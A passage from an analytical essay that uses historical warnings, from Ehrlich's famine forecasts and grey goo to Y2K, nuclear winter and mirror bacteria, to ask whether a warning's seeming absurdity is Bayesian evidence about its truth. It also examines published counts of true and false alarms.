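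Baldwin's calculation had the same weakness as Rutherford's, because it covered only the known ways of finding an aircraft. British engineers demonstrated radar less than three years later. Baldwin was closer to the truth when he called air warfare an infant with incalculable potential, since in 1945 a single aircraft destroyed most of Hiroshima. But his forecast for the next war was wrong, and the fear of bombers it encouraged was one reason for giving way to Hitler. Winston Churchill, whom Titmuss quotes, recalled that ministers had to imagine "the most frightful scenes of ruin and slaughter in London" if they quarrelled with Hitler.

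### The Population Bomb

Stanford biologist Paul Ehrlich opened *The Population Bomb* (1968) by announcing that the battle to feed humanity was over. He predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s "in spite of any crash programs embarked upon now", as quoted in Reason's *Population Doomster and False Prophet of Ecological Apocalypse Paul Ehrlich Has Died* (2026).

The book eventually sold millions of copies. Smithsonian magazine's *The Book That Incited a Worldwide Fear of Overpopulation* reports that no major newspaper reviewed it for four months, and that it became a bestseller after Ehrlich charmed a television talk show audience in 1970. By then population alarm was spreading, and the World Bank and a United Nations fund were among the funders of programmes to lower birth rates.

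Smithsonian magazine cites the economist Stephen Devereux's estimate that starvation did kill four to five million people during the 1970s, mostly because of war. World Peace Foundation's *Historic Famines* (2024) attributes Cambodia's famine to the Khmer Rouge and East Timor's to Indonesia's military campaign. It attributes Bangladesh's to floods, the legacy of civil war and an American cut in food aid. Five million deaths is a fortieth of 200 million, the smallest number that "hundreds of millions" could mean. World Peace Foundation's *Historical Trends in Famine Mortality* counts fewer than nine million famine deaths from 1970 to 2022.

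Better seeds, fertiliser and irrigation fed a great many people after Ehrlich's book appeared in 1968. About one person in four was hungry then and about one in ten was fifty years later, although the population had more than doubled. But Ehrlich could not claim afterwards that these advances had averted the famines he predicted, because he had written that no crash programme could prevent them. Plant breeders had also started work on the new crops long before 1968. Lower birth rates cannot explain the result either, because most of the people who needed food in the 1970s were already alive when the book came out.

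Ehrlich later complained that critics quoted his "scenarios" as predictions. The book does tell readers that its scenarios are only possibilities, but its opening forecast has no such qualification, and in 1970 he told CBS News that "the end" would come within fifteen years. We should judge a warning by what its author told people when they had to decide what to do.

Some of what governments did was terrible. India sterilised more than eight million people in 1975 alone, when many states demanded sterilisation in return for things like water, ration cards and medical care. Ehrlich supported sterilisation campaigns, though not the brutality. Laplace's rule can justify a small precaution against an unlikely harm, but it doesn't justify one that does serious harm itself.

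In the four-cell table, the forecasts about bombing and famine are both false warnings that seemed plausible. Baldwin and Ehrlich each extended a real trend and assumed that people would not adapt.

### Grey goo

A more outlandish warning came from the engineer Eric Drexler. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), he imagined machines the size of large molecules that could build things atom by atom, including copies of themselves. If each machine took 1,000 seconds to make a copy, one machine would become 68 billion in ten hours. Such machines might escape and consume every living thing. Drexler wrote that they could "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days", in a passage reproduced in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy*. People came to call this scenario grey goo.

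*Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000), an essay in *Wired*, brought the idea to a wide audience in April 2000. Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, wrote that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology threatened to make humans an endangered species. He wanted scientists to give up research on self-replicating technologies. Kurzweil (2000) replied in *Promise and Peril* that these developments were inevitable and argued for ethical guidelines and oversight instead.

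Many scientists refused to discuss Drexler's machines because they thought them "so self-evidently absurd as not to be worth considering", in the words of Physics World's *The future of nanotechnology* (2004). That is almost exactly what this report means by a claim seeming absurd. The article itself does examine the physics. At such small sizes, water is as thick as treacle, colliding molecules shake everything constantly, and surfaces stick together, so tiny gears and bearings would work badly. Living cells cope because billions of years of evolution have adapted them to these conditions. Grey goo would have to outperform cells, which the article considers unrealistic for at least twenty years.

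*Some Limits to Global Ecophagy* calculates that machines eating the biosphere would also be limited in speed, because they would give off a great deal of heat. Machines slow enough to warm the planet by only about 4°C would need around twenty months, and faster ones would be hotter and easier to detect.

None of this shows that grey goo is impossible. Drexler withdrew the warning because he thought nobody would have an incentive to build a runaway replicator. In a 2004 paper, he and Chris Phoenix argued that building one would be hard, and that small factories that cannot copy themselves would be a simpler and more efficient way to manufacture things. In *You have been 'grey gooed'* (2004), Drexler called the scenario an "obsolete distraction", though he insisted that no physical law forbids it. He was more worried about what people might deliberately do with advanced nanotechnology.

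Grey goo therefore lost its support without being tested, since nobody has built such a machine. The evidence against it comes from physics and from the discovery of an easier way to reach the same goal. Having an easier way would deter companies and careless inventors from building the machine, but it would deter someone who wants to cause a disaster much less.

### The Year 2000 problem

The Year 2000 problem, or Y2K, affected computer systems people already depended on. To save memory, programmers had stored years as two digits, so many programs would treat 2000 as 1900. A bank's computer calculating interest from 1999 to 2000 might subtract 99 from 00 and get minus 99 years. Anyone could check this by setting a computer's clock forward, and some systems failed early. In 1997 a Michigan grocer sued over tills that crashed when customers paid with cards expiring in 2000.

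Programmers went through old code and widened the year to four digits or had the computer treat low numbers, such as 00 to 29, as years after 1999. Estimates of the worldwide cost ranged from $300 billion to $600 billion. A centre set up with United Nations support tracked each country's progress, and Russian and American officers sat together over the New Year so that a computer error would not be mistaken for a missile attack.

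Some systems failed anyway. The United States could not process images from some of its spy satellites for several hours, and monitoring equipment at a Japanese nuclear plant stopped working without causing any danger. One of the most serious failures went unnoticed for months. A hospital computer in Sheffield miscalculated pregnant women's ages, so 154 of them received incorrect estimates of their risk of having a child with Down's syndrome.

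The economist John Quiggin has argued that most of the money spent on fixing the Y2K bug was wasted. Italy, Russia and South Korea spent far less than the United States or Britain and had about as little trouble. In the United States, many schools were unprepared and about 1.5 million small businesses had done nothing, yet few of them reported serious problems. If unrepaired computers usually led to disaster, some of these countries, schools or businesses should have suffered one.

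Countries that spent little are an imperfect comparison because they generally relied less on computers. They also had not really gone without the precaution, since they used software that foreign suppliers had already repaired and, by starting late, could concentrate on the faults that others had found to be important.

Even so, Quiggin's evidence counts heavily against the more extreme predictions, in which power grids failed and aircraft fell out of the sky. If those predictions had been right, at least one badly prepared country should have lost its electricity or its banks. The evidence counts much less against the programmers' own claim that large organisations would lose control of their bills, wages and records, because the programmers had seen the software for these tasks fail in tests. Y2K was probably an averted disaster for many organisations and a false alarm about the collapse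 of society. Waiting to see what broke would have been sensible for a small shop but not for a bank.

### Recombinant DNA

Biologists had a harder problem in the early 1970s, because nobody had seen the danger they feared from recombinant DNA, which is genetic material joined together from different organisms. In 1971 the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg was planning to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Other scientists asked what would happen if the bacteria escaped and spread cancer, and Berg postponed the experiment.

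In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to hold off on some experiments, including adding genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance to bacteria that lacked them, and inserting DNA from tumour viruses. In February 1975 about 150 people met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume, with stricter safeguards where the estimated danger was higher. For riskier experiments they wanted sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned this approach into rules for the research it funded.

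Scientists then tested whether the danger was real. Volunteers swallowed the laboratory strain of *E. coli*, which soon disappeared from their bodies. At the NIH, Malcolm Martin, Wallace Rowe and colleagues approximated the feared accident by putting the DNA of polyoma, a virus that causes tumours in rodents, into *E. coli*. Mice fed or injected with the living bacteria did not become infected. Some forms of the combined DNA infected mice when injected directly, but far less readily than the virus itself. In 1977 other biologists discovered that animal genes contain interruptions that bacteria cannot remove, so a bacterium that picked up such a gene by accident usually could not use it. The NIH began to relax its rules at the end of 1978.

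Most of these experiments were probably never likely to cause the disaster. Researchers tried to cause the harm and mostly failed, and decades of work under looser rules have not caused it either. This is better evidence than the lack of accidents under strict safeguards, which would not have been enough to show that the risk was low. The evidence doesn't apply to organisms designed to be dangerous.

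James Watson later regretted signing the 1974 letter, but nobody had done the mouse experiments when he signed. The pause lasted about seven months. It was reasonable to take that long to think if there was even a small chance that a mistake would spread cancer, although the rules that followed burdened researchers more.

### Nuclear winter

The decisive experiment on nuclear winter would be a nuclear war. In December 1983 Richard Turco, Brian Toon, Thomas Ackerman, James Pollack and Carl Sagan published the first detailed model of the idea in *Science*. It can be broken into five steps:

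1. Nuclear weapons set fire to cities.
2. The fires produce large amounts of soot.
3. Hot air carries the soot into the stratosphere, above the rain that would wash it out.
4. The soot absorbs sunlight, which warms it and lifts it higher, so it stays there for a long time.
5. Less sunlight reaches the ground, temperatures fall and crops fail.

In the main scenario of "Nuclear Winter: Global Consequences of Multiple Nuclear Explosions" (1983), a 5,000-megaton nuclear war lowered temperatures in the middle of continents to between −15°C and −25°C within weeks.

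The model treated the atmosphere as a single column of air, with no winds, no seasons and no oceans to supply warmth. In 1986 Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider reported that a three-dimensional model gave much milder cooling, closer to a nuclear autumn, though still a threat to harvests. Later models could simulate whole years and showed that the soot lingered, which restored some of the predicted severity. Schiff's *Nuclear Winter Update* cites a 2019 study that reran the 1983 scenario in modern climate models. According to *Nuclear war, nuclear winter, and the food system*, a survey of this research, the cooling would start within weeks, affect both hemispheres and be worst two to three years after the war. In 2022 Lili Xia and colleagues estimated that famine after a war between the United States and Russia could kill more than five billion people, which would still fall short of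 extinction.

According to the same survey, researchers at Los Alamos disputed the severity of these effects in 2018. They had simulated the fires from a war between India and Pakistan and found that little of the soot reached the stratosphere. Much of the disagreement is about how much would burn and how high the smoke would rise. There is less dispute that a large mass of soot would cool the planet if it reached the stratosphere.

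Real fires have tested parts of the nuclear winter argument. Palladium points out that smoke from Kuwait's burning oil wells in 1991 did not rise as predicted. Sagan had expected the fires to affect the climate across much of southern Asia, and he admitted that he had been wrong. But separate wells in a desert are a poor model of a burning city. Smoke from Canadian forest fires in 2017 did reach the stratosphere. Palladium stresses that it disappeared sooner than the nuclear winter models implied, while Schiff cites satellite data showing that sunlight lifted it higher after it arrived. The 2017 fires therefore supported the prediction that smoke would rise this way and weakened the one about how long it would last, although forest smoke contains much less soot than smoke from a city would.

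Palladium also complains that the theory's inventors wanted to frighten world leaders, and that Ehrlich was a chief organiser of the campaign to spread it. But several groups with different views have since redone the calculation, so those motives are now weak evidence about whether the theory is right.

In 2021, the US Congress asked for an official assessment of the atmospheric effects, apart from fallout, of plausible nuclear wars of different sizes, as Ross (2025) explains in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* The resulting report, the National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), identifies major uncertainties and missing data at every stage between the explosions and their effects on society. It recommends that government agencies pay for systematic comparisons between the rival models. When the committee behind the report presented it, they advised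 focusing less on extreme cases and more on the "realm of possible outcomes", according to Exchange Monitor's *NNSA and National Academies roll out study on enviro effects*.

Uncertainty at every step neither proves nor refutes nuclear winter. Suppose someone gives each of the five steps an 80% chance of happening on a large enough scale, provided the earlier ones have. The chance of a severe nuclear winter after a major war is then 0.8⁵, or about 33%. They should expect it not to happen but still account for it in their planning.

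### Mirror bacteria

The newest of these warnings came in December 2024, when 38 scientists wrote in *Science* that nobody should create mirror bacteria, which do not currently exist. Many molecules in living things could exist in two forms that mirror each other, like left and right hands. All known life uses the same form for its proteins and the same form for its DNA. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms throughout.

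Immune systems detect many germs by the shapes of their molecules, so they might respond weakly to a mirror bacterium or not at all. The viruses and microbes that normally kill bacteria might be unable to attack it for a similar reason. The group feared that it could spread through the environment and cause lethal infections in people, animals and plants. They thought such an organism was at least a decade away.

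This warning resembles grey goo, but the best objection to grey goo does not refute it. The Physics World article argued that engineers could not expect to design something better adapted to the Earth than life already is. A mirror bacterium might be badly adapted and still spread if nothing could eat it or fight it off. It could also be harmless, for example because it could use too little of the food in nature. The group considered this and concluded that the bacterium might find enough.

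Several of the signatories had been interested in making mirror cells themselves, including the synthetic biologist Kate Adamala, who gave up the work. They were arguing against their own interests, as Rowland was in 1976, so their warning deserves extra weight.

Scientists discussed the warning in 2025 at an Asilomar meeting marking the fiftieth anniversary of the recombinant DNA conference, and at later meetings in Paris and Manchester. UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary moratorium on creating mirror cells. The harder question has been where restrictions should begin. Individual mirror molecules cannot reproduce, and some could make long-lasting medicines, so chemists who work on them do not want a ban on mirror bacteria to extend to their field, and the 2024 group did not want that either.

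If no one creates mirror organisms, experience will never show whether the warning was right. Researchers can still learn something about the risk by testing how immune systems react to isolated mirror molecules, which doesn't require creating a living mirror organism.

### Tests for an averted catastrophe

A quiet outcome after precautions is only weak evidence that a warning was false. Suppose a warning is as likely to be true as false, and that if it is true, precautions will prevent the disaster 95% of the time. If everyone takes the precautions and nothing happens, the likelihood ratio is 0.95, and by Bayes' rule the probability that the warning was true falls only from 50% to 49%. Now suppose one country took no precautions, and that a true warning would have brought disaster there 80% of the time. If that country is unharmed, the ratio is 0.2 and the probability falls to 17%.

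The most useful evidence therefore comes from a place that faced the danger and did not act. That place must have been as exposed as those that did act, which was only partly true of the countries that neglected Y2K. A place that took precautions but was hit much harder can also help, as Germany does with the forecasts about bombing. For some dangers no comparison is possible. CFCs from any country reach the whole ozone layer, and an escaped mirror bacterium might spread far from the laboratory that made it, so no country could serve as an unprotected comparison.

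Small failures help to fill the gap. If a danger was real and people removed most of it, it usually still does some harm where they were late or careless, as it did in Sheffield. The size of these failures also matters. Most Y2K faults were local and staff corrected them quickly, which suggests that the repairs prevented many nuisances and some serious accidents. But this method can underestimate a danger when failures make each other worse. A hospital whose computer breaks can ask another hospital for help, but not if every hospital's computer breaks on the same morning.

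The third kind of evidence is a measured mechanism. Programmers watched software fail when they moved its clock forward, and chemists measured how fast chlorine destroys ozone, so in both cases people could estimate what would have happened without action. The wartime planners also had a number, but it came from a handful of raids. Ehrlich had measured population growth but had no comparable measurement of how much food farmers could grow.

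A mechanism can be real but too weak to do the predicted harm, which is why Martin and Rowe compared their combined DNA with the virus itself. For nuclear winter, soot certainly blocks sunlight, and the open question is how much a burning city would send into the stratosphere.

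## Whether seeming absurd predicted the outcome

People who doubt that AI is dangerous often bring up an earlier scare that came to nothing. In Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander discusses the argument that AI will be safe because people once worried about coffee, which turned out to be safe. He calls this a "coffeepocalypse" and compares it to saying that AI must be a fish because somebody once wrongly denied that halibut are fish. One false alarm shows only that some alarms are false, which people already knew.

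Alexander then realised that he had accepted the same kind of argument when it supported the opposite conclusion. He had liked the computer scientist Stuart Russell's story that Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction less than a day after Rutherford dismissed the idea. But one mistaken dismissal is no better evidence than one false alarm. To learn anything from such examples, we would have to know whether people more often panic over nothing or ignore real dangers. Alexander suspects that nobody has counted and that it may be impossible to do so.

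How the speaker found the example also matters. Someone who looks for a scare that came to nothing will always find one, so finding one is almost no evidence. An example picked at random would be slightly stronger evidence. In some cases, it is also hard to judge whether the fear was mistaken. Alexander adds in a footnote that kings and queens feared coffee houses as breeding grounds for revolution, and that revolutionaries did organise in them.

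### Three attempts at a count

A few researchers have tried to count true and false warnings, with very different results.

In *True Warnings and False Alarms*, Allan Mazur judged whether 31 health warnings that reached the American public between 1948 and 1971 were valid. He chose old cases so that later research would have had time to settle them. The warnings came from a 1977 collection by Edward Lawless, whose team had found more than 200 episodes in which news about a technology alarmed people and had picked 45 to study in detail. Mazur concluded that 18 were valid and 13 were not, according to a review of the book, Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms*.

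Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007), in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*, collected 88 cases in which somebody had claimed that a government regulated something needlessly, and accepted the claim in only four. One was the American campaign against swine flu in 1976. A new strain had infected soldiers in New Jersey and resembled the virus that killed tens of millions of people in 1918–19, so President Ford's experts voted unanimously to vaccinate the whole country. About 40 million people received the vaccine before officials stopped the programme because of a possible link with a rare nerve disease, and the epidemic never came. The other three cases were a warning label on the sweetener saccharin, a long reluctance to let companies sterilise food with radiation, and extra planting of maize to make up for a blight that did much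 less damage than expected.

Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, list how the team classified the other 84 cases. They count 28 as real risks and 32 as cases where "the jury is still out". In 11 cases, no regulator had acted. In seven, the critics had considered only part of the risk, and in six, the dispute was about whether the precaution would itself be dangerous.

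The forecasting researchers Scott Armstrong and Kesten Green looked for past alarms that resembled the one about global warming, which they consider a false alarm. *The Global Warming Alarm* (Green 2011) reports that they received 71 suggestions and kept 26. In *Research to date on Forecasting for the Manmade Global Warming Alarm*, Armstrong, Green and Soon (2011) told a committee of the US House of Representatives that none of the 26 forecasts had been correct. By their rating, governments intervened in 23 cases and did harm in 20. They called these findings preliminary, and they had published descriptions of only nine cases.

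| Count | Cases | Where the cases came from | True | False | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mazur | 31 | a 1977 collection of public controversies | 18 | 13 | 0 |
| Hansen and colleagues | 88 | claims that a regulation was needless | 28 | 4 | 56 |
| Armstrong and colleagues | 26 | suggested parallels to the alarm over global warming | 0 | 26 | 0 |

### Why the counts disagree

The share of true warnings is 58% in Mazur's list and zero in Armstrong's. In Hansen's list it depends on how one counts the 56 cases in the last column. Without them, 28 of 32 warnings were true, or 88%. If the 11 cases without regulation count as false, the share falls to 65%, and if the 32 undecided ones do too, it falls to 37%.

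Those 11 cases include the claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism. Large studies found no link, and ten of the original article's twelve authors withdrew their support for its findings. The claim was a clear false alarm, but it is not among Hansen's four because no regulator restricted the vaccine. Counting only cases where regulators acted makes sense for studying how often governments regulate harmless things, but it leaves out many of the false warnings needed to estimate how often warnings are true.

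Hansen's team also counted a risk as false only if scientists were at least 67% confident that the activity did not pose it. Such confidence is hard to reach, and Hansen and Tickner note that the World Health Organization's cancer agency had put only one substance in its category for things that probably do not cause cancer.

Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, complained that the standard for calling a risk real was looser than the standard for calling it a false alarm. Cox found that the team had treated regulators' deliberately pessimistic assumptions as true values, and ambiguous statistical associations as proven causes. Cox is right that the standards are unequal, so the count of 28 real risks is probably too high. But many of the cases that failed a stricter test would be undecided rather than false alarms, since a risk can exist without having been demonstrated. Hansen and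 Tickner accept that other researchers might sort the list differently. But they go too far in concluding that needless regulations are "few and far between" compared with missed warnings, because they checked a list of alleged overreactions and made no matching count of missed warnings.

A more basic problem is that Armstrong's list includes the warnings that asbestos causes lung disease, that leaded petrol damages the brain and that CFCs destroy ozone. These warnings were correct, so a method that finds no correct warnings on the list is flawed. The ozone forecast assumed that people would keep releasing CFCs, but governments restricted them, so the milder outcome does not count against the forecast.

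The statistician Andrew Gelman checked two of Armstrong and Green's entries that he knew about in his blog post *An interesting but flawed attempt to apply general forecasting principles*. Gelman had researched radon, a radioactive gas that seeps into houses and that most experts blame for several thousand cancers a year in the United States. Armstrong and Green had scored the radon warning −1, which on their scale means that the effect went in the opposite direction to the forecast, so radon would have to prevent cancer. They also gave −1 to the claim that power lines cause cancer, which Gelman thought should have scored 0, for no effect. One of his readers argued that the radon forecast deserved a +1, and another noticed that no case had received one.

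The results also depended on who suggested the cases. Most of Hansen's 88 came from a few books and reports by critics of regulation. The American Council on Science and Health's *A Review of the Greatest Unfounded Health Scares of Recent Times* accounts for 28 of them, some of which other critics also named. Nobody would nominate a warning that everyone accepts as true, so Hansen's count is a better measure of these critics' reliability than of the reliability of warnings. Even so, the team judged a striking number of the risks to be real.

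Mazur's list is the best of the three in this respect, because Lawless chose the cases before anyone knew how they would turn out. But Lawless followed no strict rule in choosing them, and 31 cases are too few for a precise figure. If the true rate were 40% or 75%, a result about as far off as Mazur's would not be very surprising.

Hansen's team also took several cases from Mazur, so combining the lists would count some warnings twice. The lists often differ on the warnings they share. Armstrong and colleagues treat acid rain, CFCs, radon, second-hand smoke and mercury in fish as failed forecasts, but Hansen and Tickner class all five as real risks. Wildavsky dismissed most environmental alarms in *But Is It True?* but made an exception for the ozone layer.

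Hansen and Tickner cite Mazur for the claim that mercury in fish was a false alarm. PJ Media's *Past Alarmism and the Future of Manmade Global Warming* (2011), an article about Green and Armstrong's project, argues that forecasters wrongly assumed from the known effects of high doses that very low doses would also be toxic. But the European Environment Agency devotes a chapter to Minamata, the Japanese city where industrial mercury in seafood poisoned the people who ate it. The two sides are partly judging different claims, because mercury in fish can certainly cripple people, but that doesn't settle whether an ordinary diet contains enough to harm them.

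People can also call the acid rain warning false if they remember it as "forests will die", or true if they remember it as "acid rain damages forests". A US government programme reported in 1996 that most forests showed no known damage, but that acid rain had harmed some sensitive ones, especially spruce and fir high in the mountains of the eastern United States. A fair count would require writing down exactly what each warning predicted before checking what happened.

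### Warnings that never made the lists

Even if these counts were perfect, we could not use them to determine whether seeming absurd is evidence, because the warnings on the lists had mostly seemed plausible. Armstrong and Green kept only alarms that experts, politicians and the media had endorsed. Hansen's cases were supposed to be ones where regulators had acted, and Mazur's had at least worried the public. These studies provide data mainly for the bottom row of the four-cell table, which covers warnings that seemed plausible, but calculating a likelihood ratio requires both rows.

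Warnings that nobody took up are missing too. A review in the magazine *Choice*, quoted by Mazur's publisher, points out that no comparable study exists of unheeded warnings that later proved true. Some dangers also arrive with little or no warning. The National Academies give AIDS and the Bhopal chemical disaster as examples of surprise hazards, and estimate that about two occur worldwide each year.

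Very few of the predictions on the lists are also about the end of civilisation. Most are about cancer, poisoning or damage to a particular environment. Gelman objected that radon and power lines could harm only a limited number of people, so comparing them with global warming made light of a danger without such a clear limit. He was open to learning about large risks from small ones if the researchers modelled that step, but they had not. The cases closest to global catastrophe are three warnings Armstrong includes, by Malthus, Ehrlich and Meadows, that population growth would cause famine.

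### Features that separated true warnings from false ones

Mazur also looked for features that a newspaper reader could have noticed when each warning first appeared, and he found two that helped predict the outcome.

The source of a warning was a better predictor. Warnings that came from ordinary research at a recognised scientific institution were true more than twice as often as those from government officials or citizens' groups. In an invented example that fits Mazur's totals, 15 of the 31 warnings might have come from such research, and 12 of those might have been true, compared with six of the other 16. Twelve of the 18 true warnings would then have had a scientific source, compared with three of the 13 false ones, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 2.9. With that ratio, a scientific source would raise the probability that a warning was true from 10% to 24%.

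The other feature was isolation. Warnings were more likely to be true if they appeared alone than if the news was already full of other health scares. This makes sense if one scare leads journalists and campaigners to look for the next. But the amount and tone of the coverage made no difference, and warnings that somebody had worked hard to publicise were true about as often as the rest, so a loud campaign is a poor reason to believe or reject a warning.

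Neither feature predicts the outcome every time. Rachel Carson, who warned about the pesticide DDT in *Silent Spring*, wrote as a journalist, not as a scientist at a research institution. Her book also appeared soon after a false alarm about weedkiller on cranberries and a true one about the drug thalidomide. Her warning therefore looked doubtful by Mazur's rules, though he described her as a sophisticated writer with some scientific training.

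Richard Clarke, a former White House counter-terrorism adviser, and R. P. Eddy wrote *Warnings* (2017) about experts whose correct predictions people ignored. They call these experts Cassandras, after the prophetess in Greek myth, and used their cases to build a "Cassandra Coefficient". As The Pennsylvania Gazette's *Cultivating Cassandras* explains, it covers the person giving the warning, the issue, the decision-makers and the critics. One of its questions is whether the event is, in Big Think's words, "too ridiculous to believe".

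Bayesian Investor's *Book review* (2018) lists all 24 factors in the coefficient, including "outlandishness" and "initial occurrence syndrome", which means ignoring a danger because it has never happened before. Clarke and Eddy treat both as reasons people wrongly reject good warnings. They may well be right about the cases they studied, but they chose those cases because the warnings were correct. Outlandishness could be common among true warnings that were ignored but even more common among false warnings, in which case it would still be evidence that a warning is false.

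The reviewer tried the coefficient on Bernard Madoff, the financier whose fund was a huge fraud. The book presents his case as a missed warning, but by the reviewer's scoring, its advice would have given the warnings about him a fairly low priority. The reviewer then applied the factors to other warnings, including ones about al-Qaeda in the late 1990s, and kept arriving at "maybe". The book also praises an analyst who foresaw the near-collapse of Citigroup in 2008. The reviewer, who picks investments for a living, objects that thousands of equally competent people issue such warnings about companies, and that the mistaken warnings look much like the correct ones.

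Clarke gave a more useful test in a talk that MIT News reported. He said people with sound warnings typically show their data to other experts and ask them to prove it wrong. A crank can make the same request, so the test depends on whether qualified people have really tried to prove the data wrong.

### Filling in the four-cell table

Nobody has sorted a large set of warnings by how absurd they seemed, but the historical cases from atomic energy to recombinant DNA allow a rough attempt. Each warning's row depends on how absurd it seemed to informed people before they knew the outcome.

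| | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Seemed absurd | chain reactions | strangelets, black holes in colliders |
| Seemed plausible | leaded petrol, CFCs and ozone, Y2K faults in large organisations | burning the atmosphere, polywater, bombers ending civilisation, mass famine in the 1970s, Y2K ending in social collapse, cancer from recombinant DNA |

Y2K appears twice because people made two different claims about it. Grey goo, nuclear winter and mirror bacteria are left out because nobody yet knows whether those warnings are correct.

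One of the four correct warnings seemed absurd, and so did two of the eight wrong ones. Both shares are 25%, so the likelihood ratio is 1. Taken at face value, these figures mean that seeming absurd was not evidence for or against a warning, so a warning with a 10% chance of being true would still have a 10% chance if it seemed absurd.

But several of these cases could go in a different cell. The ozone warning could go in the top row, since a DuPont official reportedly called it "pure science fiction". It is in the bottom row because the United States banned CFCs from most spray cans within four years, and governments rarely ban a product over a risk they think is not worth checking. Strangelets could move from the top row to the bottom, because Brookhaven asked four physicists to examine the risk of a strangelet disaster, even though Frank Wilczek said one was "not plausible".

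If we reclassify just these two cases, half of the correct warnings seemed absurd and only one in eight of the wrong ones did. The likelihood ratio rises to 4, so seeming absurd would be evidence for a warning and would raise the probability that our warning is correct from 10% to 31%.

Other choices push the ratio down. Suppose we leave ozone and strangelets where they were, but count polywater as seeming absurd, because sceptics could point out that the oceans were still water, and count grey goo as wrong, since even Eric Drexler withdrew the warning. Four of the nine wrong warnings then seemed absurd, the ratio is 0.56, and the probability that our warning is right falls to about 6%. If we also decide that chain reactions did not seem absurd, because Ernest Lawrence and others thought atomic power was possible, the ratio drops to zero. That would imply that a true warning can never seem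 absurd, which is not a sensible conclusion to draw from these cases.

Four correct warnings would be too few to show how often true warnings seem absurd, even if everyone agreed on how to sort them. If 60% of true warnings seem absurd, as in the invented example for Bayes' rule, a random set of four will include no more than one that seemed absurd about 18% of the time. If only 4.5% do, which would make seeming absurd close to a refutation, the set will include at least one about 17% of the time. The table's single case of a true warning that seemed absurd therefore fits both rates about equally badly, and we can't use it to judge which is closer to the truth.

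### The cases people remember

These cases are also far from a random sample. Historians often pick correct warnings because people laughed at them, since a scientist who was mocked and turned out to be right makes a much better story than one whose colleagues took the warning seriously and checked it. This biases the likelihood ratio, which compares the share of correct warnings that seemed absurd with the share of wrong warnings that did. Writing about twice as many correct warnings as wrong ones would not by itself change the ratio, because it would not change either share.

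People are more likely to remember a wrong warning if it seemed plausible at the time. They still talk about Paul Ehrlich because millions bought *The Population Bomb*. Pamphlets that predicted the end of the world and convinced nobody have usually been forgotten.

Suppose that 10 of 100 correct warnings seemed absurd, as did 900 of 1,000 false alarms. The ratio of these two rates is 0.10 ÷ 0.90, or 0.11, so seeming absurd is fairly strong evidence against a warning. Now suppose that history books record half of the correct warnings that seemed absurd (5) but only a tenth of those that seemed plausible (9). Then 36% of the correct warnings in the books seemed absurd. If the books also record 2% of the false alarms that seemed absurd (18) and half of those that seemed plausible (50), then 26% of the false alarms in the books seemed absurd. Anyone working from the books would calculate a ratio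 of about 1.3 and conclude that seeming absurd was slight evidence in a warning's favour.

The ratio of 1 in the table above is therefore probably too high. We can't easily tell by how much, because some correct warnings that seemed absurd are also missing. If the only person who foresaw a real danger gave up after receiving a few rude letters, we may have no record of the warning even though we know about the disaster.

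Stories about ridicule also tend to become exaggerated. In Slate Star Codex's *Learning To Love Scientific Consensus* (2017), Alexander checked a list of scientists whose colleagues had supposedly mocked them before accepting their ideas. One was John Logie Baird, who demonstrated an early television to a group of scientists. Alexander found no sign that they had rejected it. Someone who was there wrote that "they didn't believe it", but added that they were flabbergasted, so he seems to have meant that they were amazed. Alexander concluded that within a year everyone agreed Baird's invention was genuine. Someone who relied on the popular version would have put Baird's television in the table's row for ideas that seemed absurd, even though it had impressed people.

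Hindsight bias, by contrast, makes us think an event was more predictable than it was, once we know how it turned out. Yudkowsky's essay on cognitive biases describes an experiment about a city that chose not to pay someone to watch a drawbridge, which could block a river and cause a flood. Of the people who knew only what the city had known, 76% thought a flood was too unlikely to justify the precaution. When others also knew that a flood had happened, 57% thought it had been so likely that the city was negligent.

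Someone sorting old warnings is in the position of the second group. Correct warnings will seem to have always been reasonable and wrong ones always silly, which makes the likelihood ratio too low. Polywater, for example, sounds silly now but excited some experts in 1969, so anyone who judged it by how it sounds today would put it in the wrong row.

The best protection is to use only what people wrote before the outcome was known. Quotations from the time can still mislead. Fermi, for example, said "Nuts!" to a possibility he put at 10%. It would also help if the person sorting the warnings did not know how they turned out, though that is difficult with cases this famous.

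### Reasons for disbelief

Whether a warning seemed absurd is a fairly crude measure, because it groups people who had done a calculation with people who had merely heard something strange. For seven of the warnings, the critics' words and main reason are both on record, so we can check whether their reasons predicted the outcome better than how forcefully they spoke.

| Warning | What critics said | Main reason | Outcome |
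|---|---|---|---|
| Chain reactions | "moonshine" | proton beams used more energy than they released | correct |
| CFCs and ozone | "pure science fiction" | nobody had observed a loss of ozone | correct |
| Leaded petrol | no good grounds for a ban | no driver or pedestrian was known to have fallen ill | correct |
| Burning the atmosphere | "extremely unlikely" | air would lose energy faster than fusion could supply it | wrong |
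| Polywater | the danger was slight | water had touched quartz for billions of years without changing | wrong |
| Strangelets | "not plausible" | theory, and the survival of the Moon and stars | wrong |
| Black holes in colliders | "not credible" | gravity between the particles was far too weak | wrong |

These cases don't support the idea that stronger ridicule means a weaker warning. The two most scornful phrases, "moonshine" and "pure science fiction", were about warnings that proved correct, while the people who rejected the wrong warnings mostly sounded calmer. This is not a reason to believe whatever people mock, since writers tend to repeat scornful remarks that turned out to be wrong.

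The critics' reasons predicted the outcome much better than apparent absurdity did. We can test each reason by asking whether the danger could still be real if everything the critic said were true. It could in the case of all three correct warnings. Rutherford's figures for proton beams did not cover neutrons, the instruments of 1975 could not yet have detected the predicted ozone loss, and drivers could seem healthy while lead built up in their bodies.

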